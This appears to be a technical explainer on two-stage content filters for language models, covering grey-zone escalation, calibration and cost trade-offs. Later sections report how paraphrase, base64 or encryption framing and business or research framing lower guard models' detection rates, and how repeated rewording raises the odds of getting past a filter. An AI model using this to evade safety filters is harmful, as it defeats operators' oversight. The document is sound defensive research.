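# Grey-zone second checks: two-stage filters for reworded harmful requests

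## How a filter handles a borderline request

Companies that offer a language model to the public usually add a filter, which Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025) call a guardrail in *SoK*. The guardrail checks a user's request before it reaches the model, or the model's answer before it reaches the user, and substitutes a refusal if it finds something harmful. Anyone who wants a harmful answer therefore has to get past both the filter and the model's own training to refuse.

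Most filters use a classifier to score a request for harm and refuse the request if the score is high enough. In a two-stage filter, the first classifier, called the primary detector, still scores every request or conversation, but scores in a middle range, the grey zone, lead to a second check instead of a final decision. The second check is another classifier or judge, usually a stronger one. It can be slower and use more compute because it examines only what the primary detector passes on, often a small part of the traffic. It is meant to catch harmful requests that someone has reworded just enough to score below the refusal threshold.

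### The score and the threshold

A primary detector can be as simple as a statistical model that counts words. It can also be a guard model, which is a language model trained to classify prompts or responses as safe or unsafe. Another option is an activation probe, a small classifier that reads the protected model's internal activations (the numbers the model computes while producing its answer).

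A guard model answers with the word "safe" or "unsafe", so the filter calculates a score from the logits, the raw values the model gives the two words before it writes one. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) describe the calculation in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*. If u is the logit for "unsafe" and s is the logit for "safe", the score is e^u / (e^u + e^s). For example, a u of 2 and an s of 0 give a score of 0.88. The filter refuses any request whose score reaches its blocking threshold.

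Suppose a publisher runs a reading assistant that must never reveal the murderer in its crime novels, so "harm" here means a spoiler. A reader asks who the killer is. The primary detector scores the question 0.8, above the threshold of 0.5, and the filter blocks it. The reader then asks for a farewell letter in the voice of the guilty character, signed with that character's full name. The letter would also reveal the murderer, but the request looks like creative writing, so it scores 0.45 and passes. A request reworded this way, with different wording, framing or genre but the same harmful purpose, is called a creative paraphrase. Developers look for these by red-teaming, which means having people or programs try to defeat the system.

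Lowering the filter's threshold from 0.5 to 0.4 would catch more harmful requests but also block more harmless ones. Suppose that of 1,000 requests to the assistant, 100 seek a spoiler and 900 do not. At a threshold of 0.5, the filter blocks 80 of the 100 and, by mistake, 18 of the 900. Its recall, the share of harmful inputs that it catches, is 80%. Its false-positive rate, the share of harmless inputs that it blocks, is 2%. Twenty of these requests score between 0.4 and 0.5, of which nine seek a spoiler and eleven do not. A threshold of 0.4 would block all twenty, raising recall to 89% and the false-positive rate to 3.2%.

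If the threshold stays the same and the twenty requests go to a second check, that check blocks eight of the nine spoilers and one of the eleven harmless requests. Recall is then 88% and the false-positive rate is 2.1%. The escalation rate, the share of all traffic that goes to the second check, is 2%. Eleven spoilers still get through because they scored below 0.4. These are confident misses, harmful inputs that score below the grey zone and so never reach the second check.

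If a detector is well calibrated, about nine of every twenty requests that score around 0.45 will be spoilers. Calibration is how well a score matches the actual frequency of harm among the inputs that receive it. The usual measure is expected calibration error. Researchers sort a detector's predictions into bins by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each by the number of predictions in its bin. A detector can classify well and still be poorly calibrated. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports that Qwen3Guard and WildGuard, two of the strongest guard models in its tests, gave less reliable confidence estimates than their accuracy would suggest.

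A grey zone works only if doubtful requests get middling scores, and some guard models produce very few of those. Liu and colleagues tested nine guard models in 2024 and found that several made most of their predictions with 90% to 100% confidence. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) describes a more extreme case, a guard model that reasons in writing before its verdict and gave scores of zero or one 99.8% of the time. With that model, almost no requests would fall in a grey zone from 0.3 to 0.5.

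Developers can spread such scores out to some degree. Temperature scaling divides a detector's logits by a constant, which pulls confident scores toward the middle if the constant is above one. *Safety-Flag* (2026) reports that the method lowered calibration error for every model it tested and changed no predicted label. For a single-threshold filter at 0.5, then, nothing happens. A two-stage filter with fixed zone edges behaves differently afterwards, because a constant of 2 turns a score of 0.2 into 0.33, and a request that used to pass at once may now get a second look. (Scores stuck at exactly zero or one would stay where they are.)

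### Three places to put the grey zone

The grey zone runs from a lower edge, a, to an upper edge, b. The filter passes requests that score below a, blocks those that score b or higher, and escalates the rest. Designs place the two edges differently relative to the blocking threshold. The table uses a threshold of 0.5 and edges chosen for illustration.

| Primary score | Zone below the threshold (a = 0.3, b = 0.5) | Zone on both sides (a = 0.35, b = 0.65) | Screening (a = 0.1, no upper edge) |
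|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | pass | pass | second check |
| 0.45 | second check | second check | second check |
| 0.6 | block | second check | second check |
| 0.9 | block | block | second check |

All three designs give the farewell letter, at 0.45, a second look. What separates them is the treatment of everything else.

Placing the grey zone just below the threshold changes an existing filter the least. Every request the filter used to block stays blocked, so recall cannot fall. The false-positive rate cannot fall either, because the second check may wrongly block more requests but cannot unblock harmless ones that the primary detector has already blocked, such as one scoring 0.6.

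A borderline request gets a second check if its harm score falls within a zone around the threshold. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (Majhi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) presents GuardChain, a filter whose zone runs from 0.35 to 0.65. *COGNIT-Guard* (Chen, 2026) defines the zone by confidence, sending a request to a larger model if the first classifier gives its most likely label a probability below 0.70. With two labels, that means a harm score between 0.30 and 0.70. Chen chose the 0.70 cutoff by minimising errors on held-out data, with an extra penalty for false alarms and a cap on average delay. In a live test on 130 requests, seven (5.4%) went to the larger model.

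False alarms mattered in that design because its users ask legal questions full of alarming words, such as whether a certain kind of political post counts as a crime. Before specialised training, the larger model wrongly flagged 85 of 238 harmless questions. After training, it flagged only one. Using a larger model for the second check may therefore not reduce false alarms, at least on a kind of request the model hasn't been trained to handle.

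In the screening design, the first stage never blocks a request. It clears requests with very low scores and escalates the rest. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's two-stage system, which works this way. A false alarm at the first stage uses some computing time but doesn't annoy users, so the designer can set the lower edge very low. In the table, screening escalates the request scored 0.2, which both other designs allow. Screening also escalates more requests overall, and it can block a request only if that request reaches the second check.

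The first stage of a filter can score a request's subject matter instead of its harm. Cunningham and colleagues describe a filter at OpenAI whose first tier only determines whether the content relates to biology. If it does, a classifier that uses more compute takes over. This design has some appeal against creative paraphrase, because a rewording should lower the first score only if it disguises the subject of the request as well as its purpose.

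### What the second check can be, and whose verdict counts

The most direct choice for the second check is a larger guard model. *GLiNER Guard* (2026) pairs a classifier of 147 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) with a guard model of 8 billion, and sends the larger model only uncertain or structurally difficult cases. A general-purpose language model can also serve as the second check if the operator puts the policy in its prompt and asks for a verdict. It needs no special training, and the operator can change the policy by editing the prompt.

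An exchange classifier judges a response together with the prompt that produced it. This would make the second check much easier for the crime-novel assistant, because a letter signed by the murderer would remove any doubt left by the request for a farewell letter. However, this kind of check cannot block a request before the protected model starts answering.

The oldest option is to send uncertain cases to a human reviewer. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) describe this approach in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, a survey of classifiers that may decline to decide. The human expert reviews only a small number of cases. This works for medical images, but chatbot users will rarely wait for a reviewer, so human review of live conversations mostly has to happen afterward.

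A filter with two verdicts needs a rule for combining them. The simplest is to let the second verdict override the first, as in Chen's filter and the one by Majhi and colleagues. Two alternatives that sound sensible are to block a request only if both stages would block it, or to block it if either would. The effect of these two rules depends entirely on where in the grey zone the request lies.

The letter scored 0.45, below the threshold, so the primary detector would pass it. If a block requires both checks to agree, the second check can never block the letter, and a grey zone below the threshold is useless. If either check can block alone, the outcome is the same as when the second check overrides the first. The reverse holds for a request at 0.6, which the primary detector would block. The second check can never release that request if either check can block alone, but it decides the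 outcome if both must agree.

With a weighted average, both stages affect the final score. Anthropic's system averages logits, with a weight of 0.55 on the first stage and 0.45 on the second. If the letter scores 0.45 and then 0.9, the combined score is 0.71, which is above a threshold of 0.5. But a request that scores 0.2 and then 0.8 gets 0.47 and passes, although the second check alone would have blocked it. Averaging can correct an error that only the second check makes, but it also means that a disguise that fools the first stage lowers the combined score even when the second check detects the harm.

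### Two meanings of "borderline"

People call two kinds of request borderline, and both may score 0.45. In the first kind, the policy itself is unclear or disputed. If a reader asks the publisher's assistant whether the detective survives to the end of the book, one publisher would call that a spoiler and another wouldn't, regardless of the detector's score. In the second kind, the policy is clear and only the detector's classification is uncertain, as with the farewell letter, which any publisher would call a spoiler.

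A stronger classifier can resolve doubt about the letter because that question has a right answer. For the question about the detective, somebody has to decide what the rule is, because a stronger classifier will just apply some policy more consistently, and that policy may not be the operator's.

Qwen3Guard, a family of guard models from the Qwen team, labels content as safe, controversial or unsafe. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) reserves "controversial" for content whose harmfulness depends on the context or the application. An operator chooses whether to treat controversial content as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode), and no second model is involved.

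This choice has a large effect on the report's results on two public sets of test prompts. The results are given as F1 scores, which combine recall with the share of flagged items that really were harmful. On Aegis, a set with strict labels, the largest Qwen3Guard model scores 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode. On OpenAI's more permissive moderation set, the same model scores 68.8 in strict mode and 81.3 in loose mode. A second check on these disputed prompts would therefore look excellent or mediocre depending on whose labels it had to match.

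However, the Qwen team's method of building the label blurs the distinction again. They split their training data into two halves and trained two models on each half, using different proportions of safe and unsafe examples so that one model leaned toward "unsafe" and the other toward "safe". Both models then labelled the other half, and any example they disagreed on became "controversial". But disagreement between two models is as much a sign of uncertain detectors as of a disputed policy. A plainly harmful request in an unusual disguise could split the models just as a truly contested one would, and a filter in loose mode would then let it pass. An operator can't tell from the label which kind of doubt produced it.

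### Where the idea comes from

The oldest precursor of the two-stage filter is the reject option, which lets a classifier decline to answer. Chow (1957) studied machines that read printed characters, and assigned weights to errors, rejections and correct recognition to find the best possible system. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) gives the resulting rule, which is to reject whenever the probability of the most likely label falls below 1 − λ, where λ is the penalty for a rejection and the penalty for an error is 1. Answering carries an expected penalty equal to the chance of being wrong, and rejecting carries a penalty of λ, so the machine should choose the option with the smaller penalty. If a second check carries a penalty of 0.3, the rule escalates everything with a confidence below 0.70, which is exactly the zone in Chen's filter.

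Chow's rule assumes that the probabilities are correct. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that the rule is no longer optimal when they contain errors, and proposes a separate reject threshold for each class. With separate thresholds, a harm filter's grey zone can extend further on one side of the blocking threshold than on the other or, in the extreme case, lie entirely below it.

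Hendrickx and colleagues distinguish two reasons for a model to reject an input. In ambiguity rejection, the model cannot reliably tell the classes apart in some region. In novelty rejection, the input is too unlike the training data, and they include inputs built to mislead the classifier among the causes. The difference matters for reworded requests because a score near the threshold is a sign of ambiguity, while a creative paraphrase may well be novel. A detector may give a novel input a very low score rather than a middling one, and so miss the paraphrase with high confidence.

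The screening design comes from computer vision. Almost none of the many small windows in an image contain a face, so Viola and Jones (2001), in *Rapid Object Detection Using a Boosted Cascade of Simple Features*, ran a chain of classifiers over them. Simple early stages discarded most windows, and the heavier computation went to the promising ones. Their detector processed 15 frames per second. In a set of slides, Viola (2001) gives figures for a small version. The first stage uses a single feature, keeps every face and lets through about half of the windows without one. A second stage with five features reduces that share to 20%, and a third with twenty features reduces it to 2%. Each stage can let through many windows without a face but must miss hardly any faces, because later stages don't check discarded windows.

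Language model cascades apply the same approach to text. FrugalGPT, as Majhi and colleagues summarise it, passes a question along a series of increasingly capable models based on estimates of answer quality, so the expensive models handle fewer questions. SafeRoute applies the idea to safety filters, using a separate router trained to recognise hard prompts and send them to a larger guard model while a smaller one handles the rest. The router therefore does not rely on the small guard model's own score, which a creative paraphrase lowers.

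## What theory says about when a second check helps

A grey zone just below the blocking threshold leaves every outright block in place, so its effect on recall takes one line to write down. Let B be the share of harmful inputs that the primary detector blocks outright, G the share that scores inside the zone, and r the second check's recall on the harmful inputs inside the zone. Then:

system recall = B + G × r

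False positives follow the same pattern. If the primary detector blocks a share B₀ of harmless inputs, a further share G₀ lands in the zone, and the second check wrongly flags a share f of those, then:

system false-positive rate = B₀ + G₀ × f

Since r can't exceed 1, recall can't exceed B + G, the share of harmful inputs that score at or above the zone's lower edge. Even a perfect second check can't raise recall above this limit, because it never receives the confident misses.

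### A worked example

Suppose the publisher's reading assistant now receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 1,000 seek a spoiler. The primary detector blocks 70% of the spoiler requests, places 15% in the grey zone and scores the other 15% below it. It blocks 0.1% of the 999,000 harmless requests and places 2% in the grey zone. The second check catches 80% of the spoiler requests it examines and wrongly flags 2% of the harmless ones.

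| Filter | Spoiler requests blocked | Recall | Harmless requests blocked | Requests escalated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primary detector alone | 700 | 70% | 999 | 0 |
| Second check on the zone | 820 | 82% | about 1,399 | 20,130 |
| Threshold lowered to the zone's lower edge | 850 | 85% | 20,979 | 0 |

The second check stops 120 more spoilers and wrongly blocks about 400 more harmless requests, or 3.3 for each extra catch. Lowering the threshold stops 150 more spoilers but adds 133 false blocks for each one. The second check adds fewer because it examines only 2% of harmless traffic and wrongly blocks 2% of that, or 0.04% of all harmless requests. If it examined all the traffic with the same error rate, it would wrongly block about 20,000 requests.

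Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades*, distinguish a stage's error rate on the queries it settles from its contribution to the system's overall error rate. In their example, a stage settles 10 of 100 queries and gets two wrong, so its error rate is 20% but its contribution is 2%. Only one stage settles each query, so the contributions add up to the system's overall error rate.

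The publisher's filter misses 18% of spoiler requests. Of those 18 percentage points, 3 come from the second check, which lets through 30 of the 150 requests it examines, and 15 are confident misses. A perfect second check would therefore recover only 3 points. Confident misses can be far more common than in this example. Majhi and colleagues measured them at 72% for attacks from sources that their primary detector had not been trained on.

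### What a wider zone is worth

Moving the lower edge down raises the ceiling, but it also sends more harmless requests to the second check. Let M be the cost of a miss, A the cost of a false alarm, and k the cost of running the second check once, including the user's wait. If a lower edge would add h harmful and n harmless requests to the zone, the wider zone is worth having if:

h × r × M > n × f × A + (h + n) × k

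Here r and f are the second check's rates on the added requests. Suppose the publisher thinks a spoiled novel is as bad as fifty wrongly refused readers, and the compute for one run of the second check is as bad as a hundredth of a false alarm. In units of one false alarm, the existing zone has a benefit of 120 × 50 = 6,000 and a harm of about 600. Suppose the next band of scores down holds 20 spoiler requests and 50,000 harmless ones. The second check would catch 16 of the 20, a benefit of 800, but it would also raise 1,000 false alarms and use compute equivalent to another 500, so the publisher should leave the edge where it is.

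By the same arithmetic, a second check on the existing zone makes sense only when a miss is between about 5 and 646 times as bad as a false alarm. Above that range, the publisher would do better to block everything in the zone, because the 30 spoilers that get past the second check would do more harm than the more than 19,000 extra false alarms.

Few operators know the value of M. *Economic Evaluation of LLMs* (Zellinger and Thomson, 2025) defines the price of an error as what the operator would pay to avoid one. For medical diagnosis, it estimates this price at about $333 by multiplying a typical malpractice payout of $500,000 by the chance that a wrong diagnosis leads to a lawsuit. A company that filters requests for dangerous information has no comparable payout data.

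The usual way around this is to set a target and derive the cost from it. *Adaptive Covariate Acquisition for Minimizing Total Cost of Classification* (2020) notes that doctors find it hard to put a cost on a preventable death and commonly require 95% recall instead. It shows how to calculate the cost of a miss implied by that requirement. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) starts from a limit on false positives. It seeks the highest recall for bank fraud at a 5% false-positive rate and derives a ratio of costs from that limit. An operator who fixes a false-positive limit has therefore implicitly set a cost for a miss.

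The harm from a missed request can change, for example when the protected model becomes more capable and its harmful answers more useful. *Removable Defects* (2026) argues that a system is badly built if its escalation threshold can't change with the stakes.

If misses are harmful enough, running a strong classifier on everything may be better than using two stages. Zellinger and Thomson compared a large model with cascades that used it only when a smaller model was unsure, on 250 hard mathematics questions. When delay cost nothing, the large model alone generally did better once an error cost more than $0.10. When delay cost $10 a minute, that threshold rose to $1,000. The result doesn't carry over directly to filters, where nearly all the traffic is harmless and a strong classifier that examines everything has many more chances to raise a false alarm. But it suggests that saving compute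 is a weak reason on its own to keep the grey zone narrow when a miss would be serious.

### Chow's rule with an imperfect second check

For two labels, Chow's rule escalates every request whose probability of harm lies between the rejection penalty and one minus that penalty. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues, 2020) points out that the filter only has to determine whether the probability is above or below each threshold, not its exact value. With a penalty of 0.2, a detector that scores a request 0.99 when it should score 0.90 still makes the same decision, because both scores are above 0.8.

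The rule gives both kinds of error the same cost. It also assumes, as Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, observe, that whoever receives the rejected cases always gets them right. Neither assumption suits a harm filter, but the edges are easy to recalculate without them. For a request with probability p of being harmful, the expected costs are:

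- pass: p × M
- block: (1 − p) × A
- escalate: k + p × (1 − r) × M + (1 − p) × f × A

Escalating has a lower expected loss than passing if p is above (k + fA) / (rM + fA), and a lower expected loss than blocking if p is below ((1 − f)A − k) / ((1 − f)A + (1 − r)M). With a perfect second check and a loss of 1 for either kind of error, these thresholds reduce to k and 1 − k, as in Chow's rule.

With the publisher's costs, the edges are 0.075% and 8.8%. They are so low because a miss costs fifty times as much as a false alarm. The zone in the worked example falls between them, since 150 of its 20,130 requests, or about 0.75%, are attempts to get a spoiler.

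These are real probabilities of harm in live traffic, and a detector's scores may differ greatly from them. A filter that gives such requests scores of 0.3 to 0.5 probably learned its scale from data in which harm was far more common. An operator who applied the formula's edges to the raw scores would put the zone in the wrong place.

An operator can choose the edges of the grey zone without trusting the scores as probabilities. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) describes a rule that uses the ROC curve, which plots recall against the false-positive rate at every threshold. The operator picks the two points on the curve that give the lowest total cost. This takes labelled examples and a table of costs, and in theory it is equivalent to Chow's rule. The labelled examples still have to resemble the traffic, which is a problem if users start wording their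 requests in ways that nobody has labelled yet.

### When the score is a sound reason to escalate

The analysis so far holds the second check's accuracy constant throughout the zone. Jitkrittum and colleagues drop that assumption and derive the best escalation rule for two classifiers. It escalates an input if the second classifier's chance of being right exceeds the first's by more than the penalty for running the second. The filter can't apply this rule directly, because it would have to run the second check to find out whether running it was worthwhile.

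Escalating on the first classifier's confidence alone does just as well, provided that ranking inputs by how likely the first classifier is to be right gives the same order as ranking them by its advantage over the second. The inputs on which the first classifier is least reliable then gain most from escalation. This condition holds most simply when the second classifier is equally reliable on every input. *UCCI* (2026) proves a similar result for language model cascades, where a threshold on a calibrated probability of error is the cheapest policy that uses only the small model's uncertainty. By the paper's own account, its most restrictive assumption is that the large model's accuracy stays the same whichever queries it receives.

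Jitkrittum and colleagues then broke the condition in three ways, all with image classifiers. In the first experiment, the second model was a specialist trained almost entirely on images of dogs, and confidence-based escalation kept sending it pictures of other things. In the second, they gave random labels to the training images of up to 25 of 100 classes, and the first model's low confidence led it to escalate images that the second model classified no better. In the third, some classes had only a tenth as many training images as the rest, while the test set was balanced. A small network trained to predict from the first model's outputs when escalation would help did better than confidence-based escalation in all three settings.

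A filter can run into each of these problems. In Chen's filter, the larger model handled legal questions badly until it had specialised training. Disputed policy questions, such as whether the detective's survival counts as a spoiler, act like noisy labels, and escalating requests that raise them is wasted effort.

Creative paraphrase resembles the third case, a change between the training data and the traffic, which is the most damaging of the three. Suppose one reader asks a slightly veiled question that scores 0.45, and another asks for a crossword whose answers spell out the murderer's name, which scores 0.05. If the second check would judge either request correctly 80% of the time, while the primary detector judges half of the veiled questions correctly and almost none of the crosswords, escalation gains 30 percentage points of accuracy on the first kind and nearly 80 on the second.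 A grey zone escalates only the veiled question, so it helps with rewordings that lower the score a little but misses those that lower it a lot, where a second check would improve accuracy most.

A learned escalation rule is the obvious remedy, but a harm filter gives it less information than an image classifier does. The network in the image experiments received the first model's probabilities for every class. A harm detector with two labels gives a single number, so a rule that uses only that number can't distinguish a disguised request scored at 0.05 from an innocent one with the same score. To separate them, the rule has to use the request itself, as SafeRoute's router does.

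Even with more information, the gains are uncertain. Jitkrittum and colleagues found that their network could overfit, performing well on its training data but failing on new images. *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model*, a 2026 study of a small model that can pass its least confident answers to a larger one, found no detectable advantage for a learned rule over the model's top probability at any escalation rate. Across 1,218 prompts, the interval around each estimated difference in accuracy extended less than half a percentage point either way. For ordinary inputs, the top probability may therefore be hard to improve on.

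Escalating more items can lower accuracy, even if compute is unlimited. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) varied how many items each judge in a chain sent to the next when checking model output for false statements. For three types of error, accuracy peaked when the first judge sent on 20% to 30% of items and eventually fell at higher rates. For another type, every tested rate of escalation reduced accuracy. Widening a grey zone that lies below the threshold can't reduce recall, so any loss of accuracy there would come from false alarms.

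### Errors that both stages make

The recall formula will tend to overstate the gain if r is taken from a classifier's performance on a general test set, which is the number developers usually have. *Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling* (Zellinger and Thomson, 2025) describes an adverse selection effect, in which the large model's error rate rises on the queries it receives because the small model has already kept the easy ones.

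The possible error is large. Suppose the publisher's second check would miss 100 of all 1,000 spoiler requests, a recall of 90%. If none of those 100 are in the zone, r is 100% and the system's recall reaches the ceiling of 85%. If all of them are, the second check catches only 50 of the 150 spoiler requests in the zone, so r is 33% and the system's recall is 75%. False alarms can also be concentrated in the zone. A false-positive rate of 0.1% on all harmless traffic means 999 false alarms, and if all of them are in the zone, f is 5%.

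In *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, Zellinger and Thomson give a formula that separates these effects. If a cascade escalates a share d of inputs, and e₁ and e₂ are the two models' error rates on all inputs, then:

cascade error = (1 − d) × e₁ + d × e₂ + Cov(D, E₂) − Cov(D, E₁)

D is 1 when the cascade escalates an input and 0 otherwise, and E₁ and E₂ are 1 when the respective model would get that input wrong. The first two terms give the error rate if the cascade escalated inputs at random. Cov(D, E₁) is the covariance between escalation and the first model's errors, and it is large when the cascade escalates the inputs that the first model gets wrong. Cov(D, E₂) is the error added by escalating inputs that the second model also tends to get wrong.

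For the publisher's spoiler requests, e₁ is 30%, d is 15%, and e₂ is 10% with the second check just described. Random escalation would leave a miss rate of 27%. Choosing by score lowers that by 10.5 points, to 16.5%. If r in the zone is 80% instead of the 90% expected from the general test, shared difficulty adds back 1.5 points, giving the 18% in the worked example.

One of Zellinger and Thomson's mathematics cascades shows how much the choice of inputs matters. Llama 3.1 405B was less accurate than the smaller Llama 3.3 70B, but it made a much better first stage because it was better at detecting its own wrong answers. A developer who picks the primary detector by accuracy alone could therefore pick the wrong one. Llama 3.1 405B also graded the answers in the experiment, which may have inflated its results, though Zellinger and Thomson think the effect was small.

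The two stages are most likely to share errors when they have learned from similar data or rely on the same clues. If a letter's literary framing hides its purpose from one guard model, a larger model of the same family may well miss that purpose too. Classifiers of different kinds can share fewer mistakes. Majhi and colleagues found a 23% overlap between the errors of two very different classifiers on familiar attacks.

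To measure r properly, the operator has to run the second check on harmful requests that the primary detector placed in the zone, and these are scarce. The publisher would have to label 20,130 escalated requests to find 150 spoilers, and an estimate of 80% based on 150 examples would still have a margin of error of about 6 points either way. Red-teamers can write more examples, but those may not resemble what real users send.

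Some operators care more about false alarms and block a request only when both stages flag it. Suppose the publisher sends every request the primary detector would block to the second check, which confirms 95% of the 700 spoiler requests and 20% of the 999 harmless ones. False blocks fall from 999 to about 200, and recall falls from 70% to 66.5%. Recall under this rule can't exceed B, because it equals B multiplied by the share of caught spoiler requests that the second check confirms.

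The publisher could instead let the second check overrule the primary detector in both directions, in the zone and above it. With the same figures, that would block 785 spoiler requests and about 600 harmless ones. This is 35 fewer spoiler requests and about 800 fewer harmless ones than if the second check were used only in the zone below the threshold.

### Ten attempts at the same request

Recall describes a single attempt, but a user who is refused can reword the question and try again. If each attempt has probability p of passing the filter, the chance that at least one of k independent attempts passes is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) derive this formula for repeated tries at one problem in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* At 82% recall, p is 0.18, and the chance that at least one of ten attempts passes is about 86%. It would be 97% without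 the second check and 80% with a perfect second check.

The second check raises the average number of attempts needed from 3.3 to 5.6. But to hold the chance of success within ten attempts to 10%, the filter would need a recall of about 99% on each attempt, far above the 85% ceiling in this example.

The 86% figure assumes that attempts are independent, which is doubtful, so it could be too high or too low. It is too high if some requests are much harder to disguise than others. Suppose half of the spoilers have a 2% chance of passing on each attempt and half have a 34% chance. The average is still 18%, but the average chance of success within ten attempts drops to 58%. In the extreme case, where 18% of requests always pass and the rest never do, repetition doesn't help and the figure stays at 18%. Schaeffer and colleagues show that a few problems with very low success rates can make the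 average rise much more slowly with repeated attempts than the success rate on any single problem. Zellinger and Thomson note in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs* that repeated samples from a model behave like independent trials only if the query changes at random each time. Ten rewordings of one request differ in their text but share a purpose, so they are only partly independent.

The figure is too low if people learn from refusals. Someone who sees that the word "killer" triggers a refusal will stop using it. If the chance of passing starts at 18% and rises by three percentage points with every attempt, the chance that at least one of ten attempts passes is 98%. Even the first attempt may have a better than 18% chance, because recall was measured on a fixed set of test requests, and a determined person will choose wordings that tend to score low.

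The operator can also notice ten refused requests from one account much more easily than one. If attempts are independent and the publisher suspends an account after three refusals, there is a 45% chance that a spoiler gets through before the suspension. The reader can raise that chance by opening another account.

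## Tests of how single detectors score reworded requests

A grey zone helps with a reworded request only if the request's score falls inside the zone, and recall doesn't show whether it does. The publisher's primary detector misses 300 of 1,000 spoiler requests, so its recall is 70%. Recall would be the same if all 300 scored 0.45, where a second check would examine them all, or 0.02, where it would examine none.

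A grey zone from 0.3 to 0.5 also spans only a small range of gaps between a guard model's "unsafe" and "safe" logits. A score of 0.5 means a gap of zero, 0.3 means −0.85, and 0.01 means −4.6. If the rewordings that pass the filter were spread evenly over gaps from 0 to −4.6, only about 18% would land in the zone. Whether a rewording lands there also depends on the request's original score. Lowering the gap by 5 takes a request from 0.99 to 0.40, inside the zone, but takes one from 0.80 to 0.03, below it.

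A direct test would reword a harmful request, confirm that the new version still asks for the same thing, and compare the detector's scores for the two versions. Researchers have mostly published counts of flagged prompts instead of scores, and they often change more than the wording.

### Paraphrase, obfuscation and a change of dataset

A reader who asks the publisher's assistant for a farewell letter instead of the murderer's name is paraphrasing. A reader who swaps letters for digits, or encodes the question in base64, a standard way of writing data as letters and digits, is using character-level obfuscation, and anyone who decodes the text gets the original words back. In dataset shift, developers test the detector on requests from a source other than its training data, without rewording them. These requests can differ in topic, length and labelling rules as well as in wording, so a fall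 in recall after dataset shift is only weak evidence about paraphrase.

The closest thing to a true paraphrase test of harmful text uses prompts for image generators. In *Harnessing Hyperbolic Geometry for Harmful Prompt Detection and Sanitization*, Maljkovic, Briglia and colleagues (2026) tested their own detector, HyPE, and four others against an attack that rewrites prompts in a different style. The attack queries the detector and uses its predictions to guide the rewriting, so the paraphrases are tailored to each detector. A strength setting controls how much of the prompt the attack rewrites.

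They also tested obfuscated prompts, in which another attack had replaced sensitive words with short fragments until a keyword filter stopped flagging the prompts. The table gives recall on versions of the same dataset.

| Detector | Unchanged | Obfuscated | Paraphrased, strength 0.4 | Paraphrased, strength 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HyPE | 98% | 67% | 67% | 58% |
| NSFW-Classifier | 80% | 65% | 65% | 57% |
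| Latent Guard | 52% | 18% | 0% | 0% |
| DiffGuard | 36% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| Detoxify | 26% | 7% | 0% | 0% |

Paraphrasing lowered every detector's recall at least as much as obfuscation did, and it lowered three detectors' recall to zero. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the paraphrasing attack got feedback from each detector, while the obfuscating attack only had to get past a keyword filter. The paper also doesn't report checking whether the paraphrases kept their harmful meaning, so some of the lost recall may be correct verdicts on prompts that had become harmless. HyPE scores a prompt by the distance between its representation and a fixed centre, but the results include only verdicts.

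Results for language-model filters are more mixed. In *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, Xin, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 417 harmful prompts from public benchmarks and paired each with a harmless prompt on the same topic. They ran ten attacks on seven language models and recorded how often each of six filters flagged the attack prompts or the models' answers. One attack rewrites a request and places it inside an invented scenario. Another encrypts the request and presents it as a code-completion task. The table shows how often three of the filters flagged the prompts, with a range where the result depended on the targeted model.

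| Filter | Plain harmful prompts | Rewritten into a scenario | Encrypted in a coding task |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation API | 77% | 29–86% | 1–10% |
| LlamaGuard | 96% | 81–99% | 35–56% |
| o3, asked for a verdict | 99% | 71–98% | 97–99% |

For six of the seven target models, the moderation API flagged no more than 42% of the rewritten prompts. The detection rate of LlamaGuard, a guard model from Meta, fell much less. Encryption reduced detection by both more than rewriting did, but it barely affected o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. The effect of a rewording therefore depends heavily on the detector, and results for obfuscation don't reliably predict results for paraphrase. An operator can also decode some obfuscated text before scoring it, but there is no equivalent step for a rewording such as a farewell letter.

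### Prompts from a new source

Some of the largest drops in detector performance occur when the dataset changes. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten public guard models on 1,445 prompts in 21 categories. Most prompts came from public collections, but Young wrote 145 new ones, about half of which present a harmful request as business or research.

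Qwen3Guard-8B was the most accurate on the public prompts, at 91.0%, but fell to 33.8% on the new ones. WildGuard-7B fell from 87.1% to 41.5%. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B fell only from 56.2% to 49.7%, but it was mediocre throughout and judged only 66% of the harmless prompts correctly. The public figures include harmless prompts, but Qwen3Guard's drop also appears on harmful prompts alone. Young's totals imply that it caught about 90% of the harmful public prompts and about a third of the harmful new ones.

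Detection depended heavily on how the request was framed. Taken together, the models passed 87% of the business-framed attacks and 74% of the research-framed ones as safe. On JailbreakBench, a public set of mostly blunt requests, they passed 8% to 24%, depending on the category.

This looks like strong evidence that professional framing defeats guard models, but the new prompts aren't rewordings of the public ones. They ask for different things, and some are open to dispute. One asks what security mechanisms protect against social engineering, which a security trainer might well ask. Annotators agreed closely on the labels, but an operator with a different policy could still call several of these prompts harmless. Part of the fall may therefore come from disagreement over policy. Young also points out that the public prompts may have been in the models' training data, which would inflate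 the first figure. (The paper's own counts by source add up to 1,545 prompts, a discrepancy too small to explain a fall of 57 points.)

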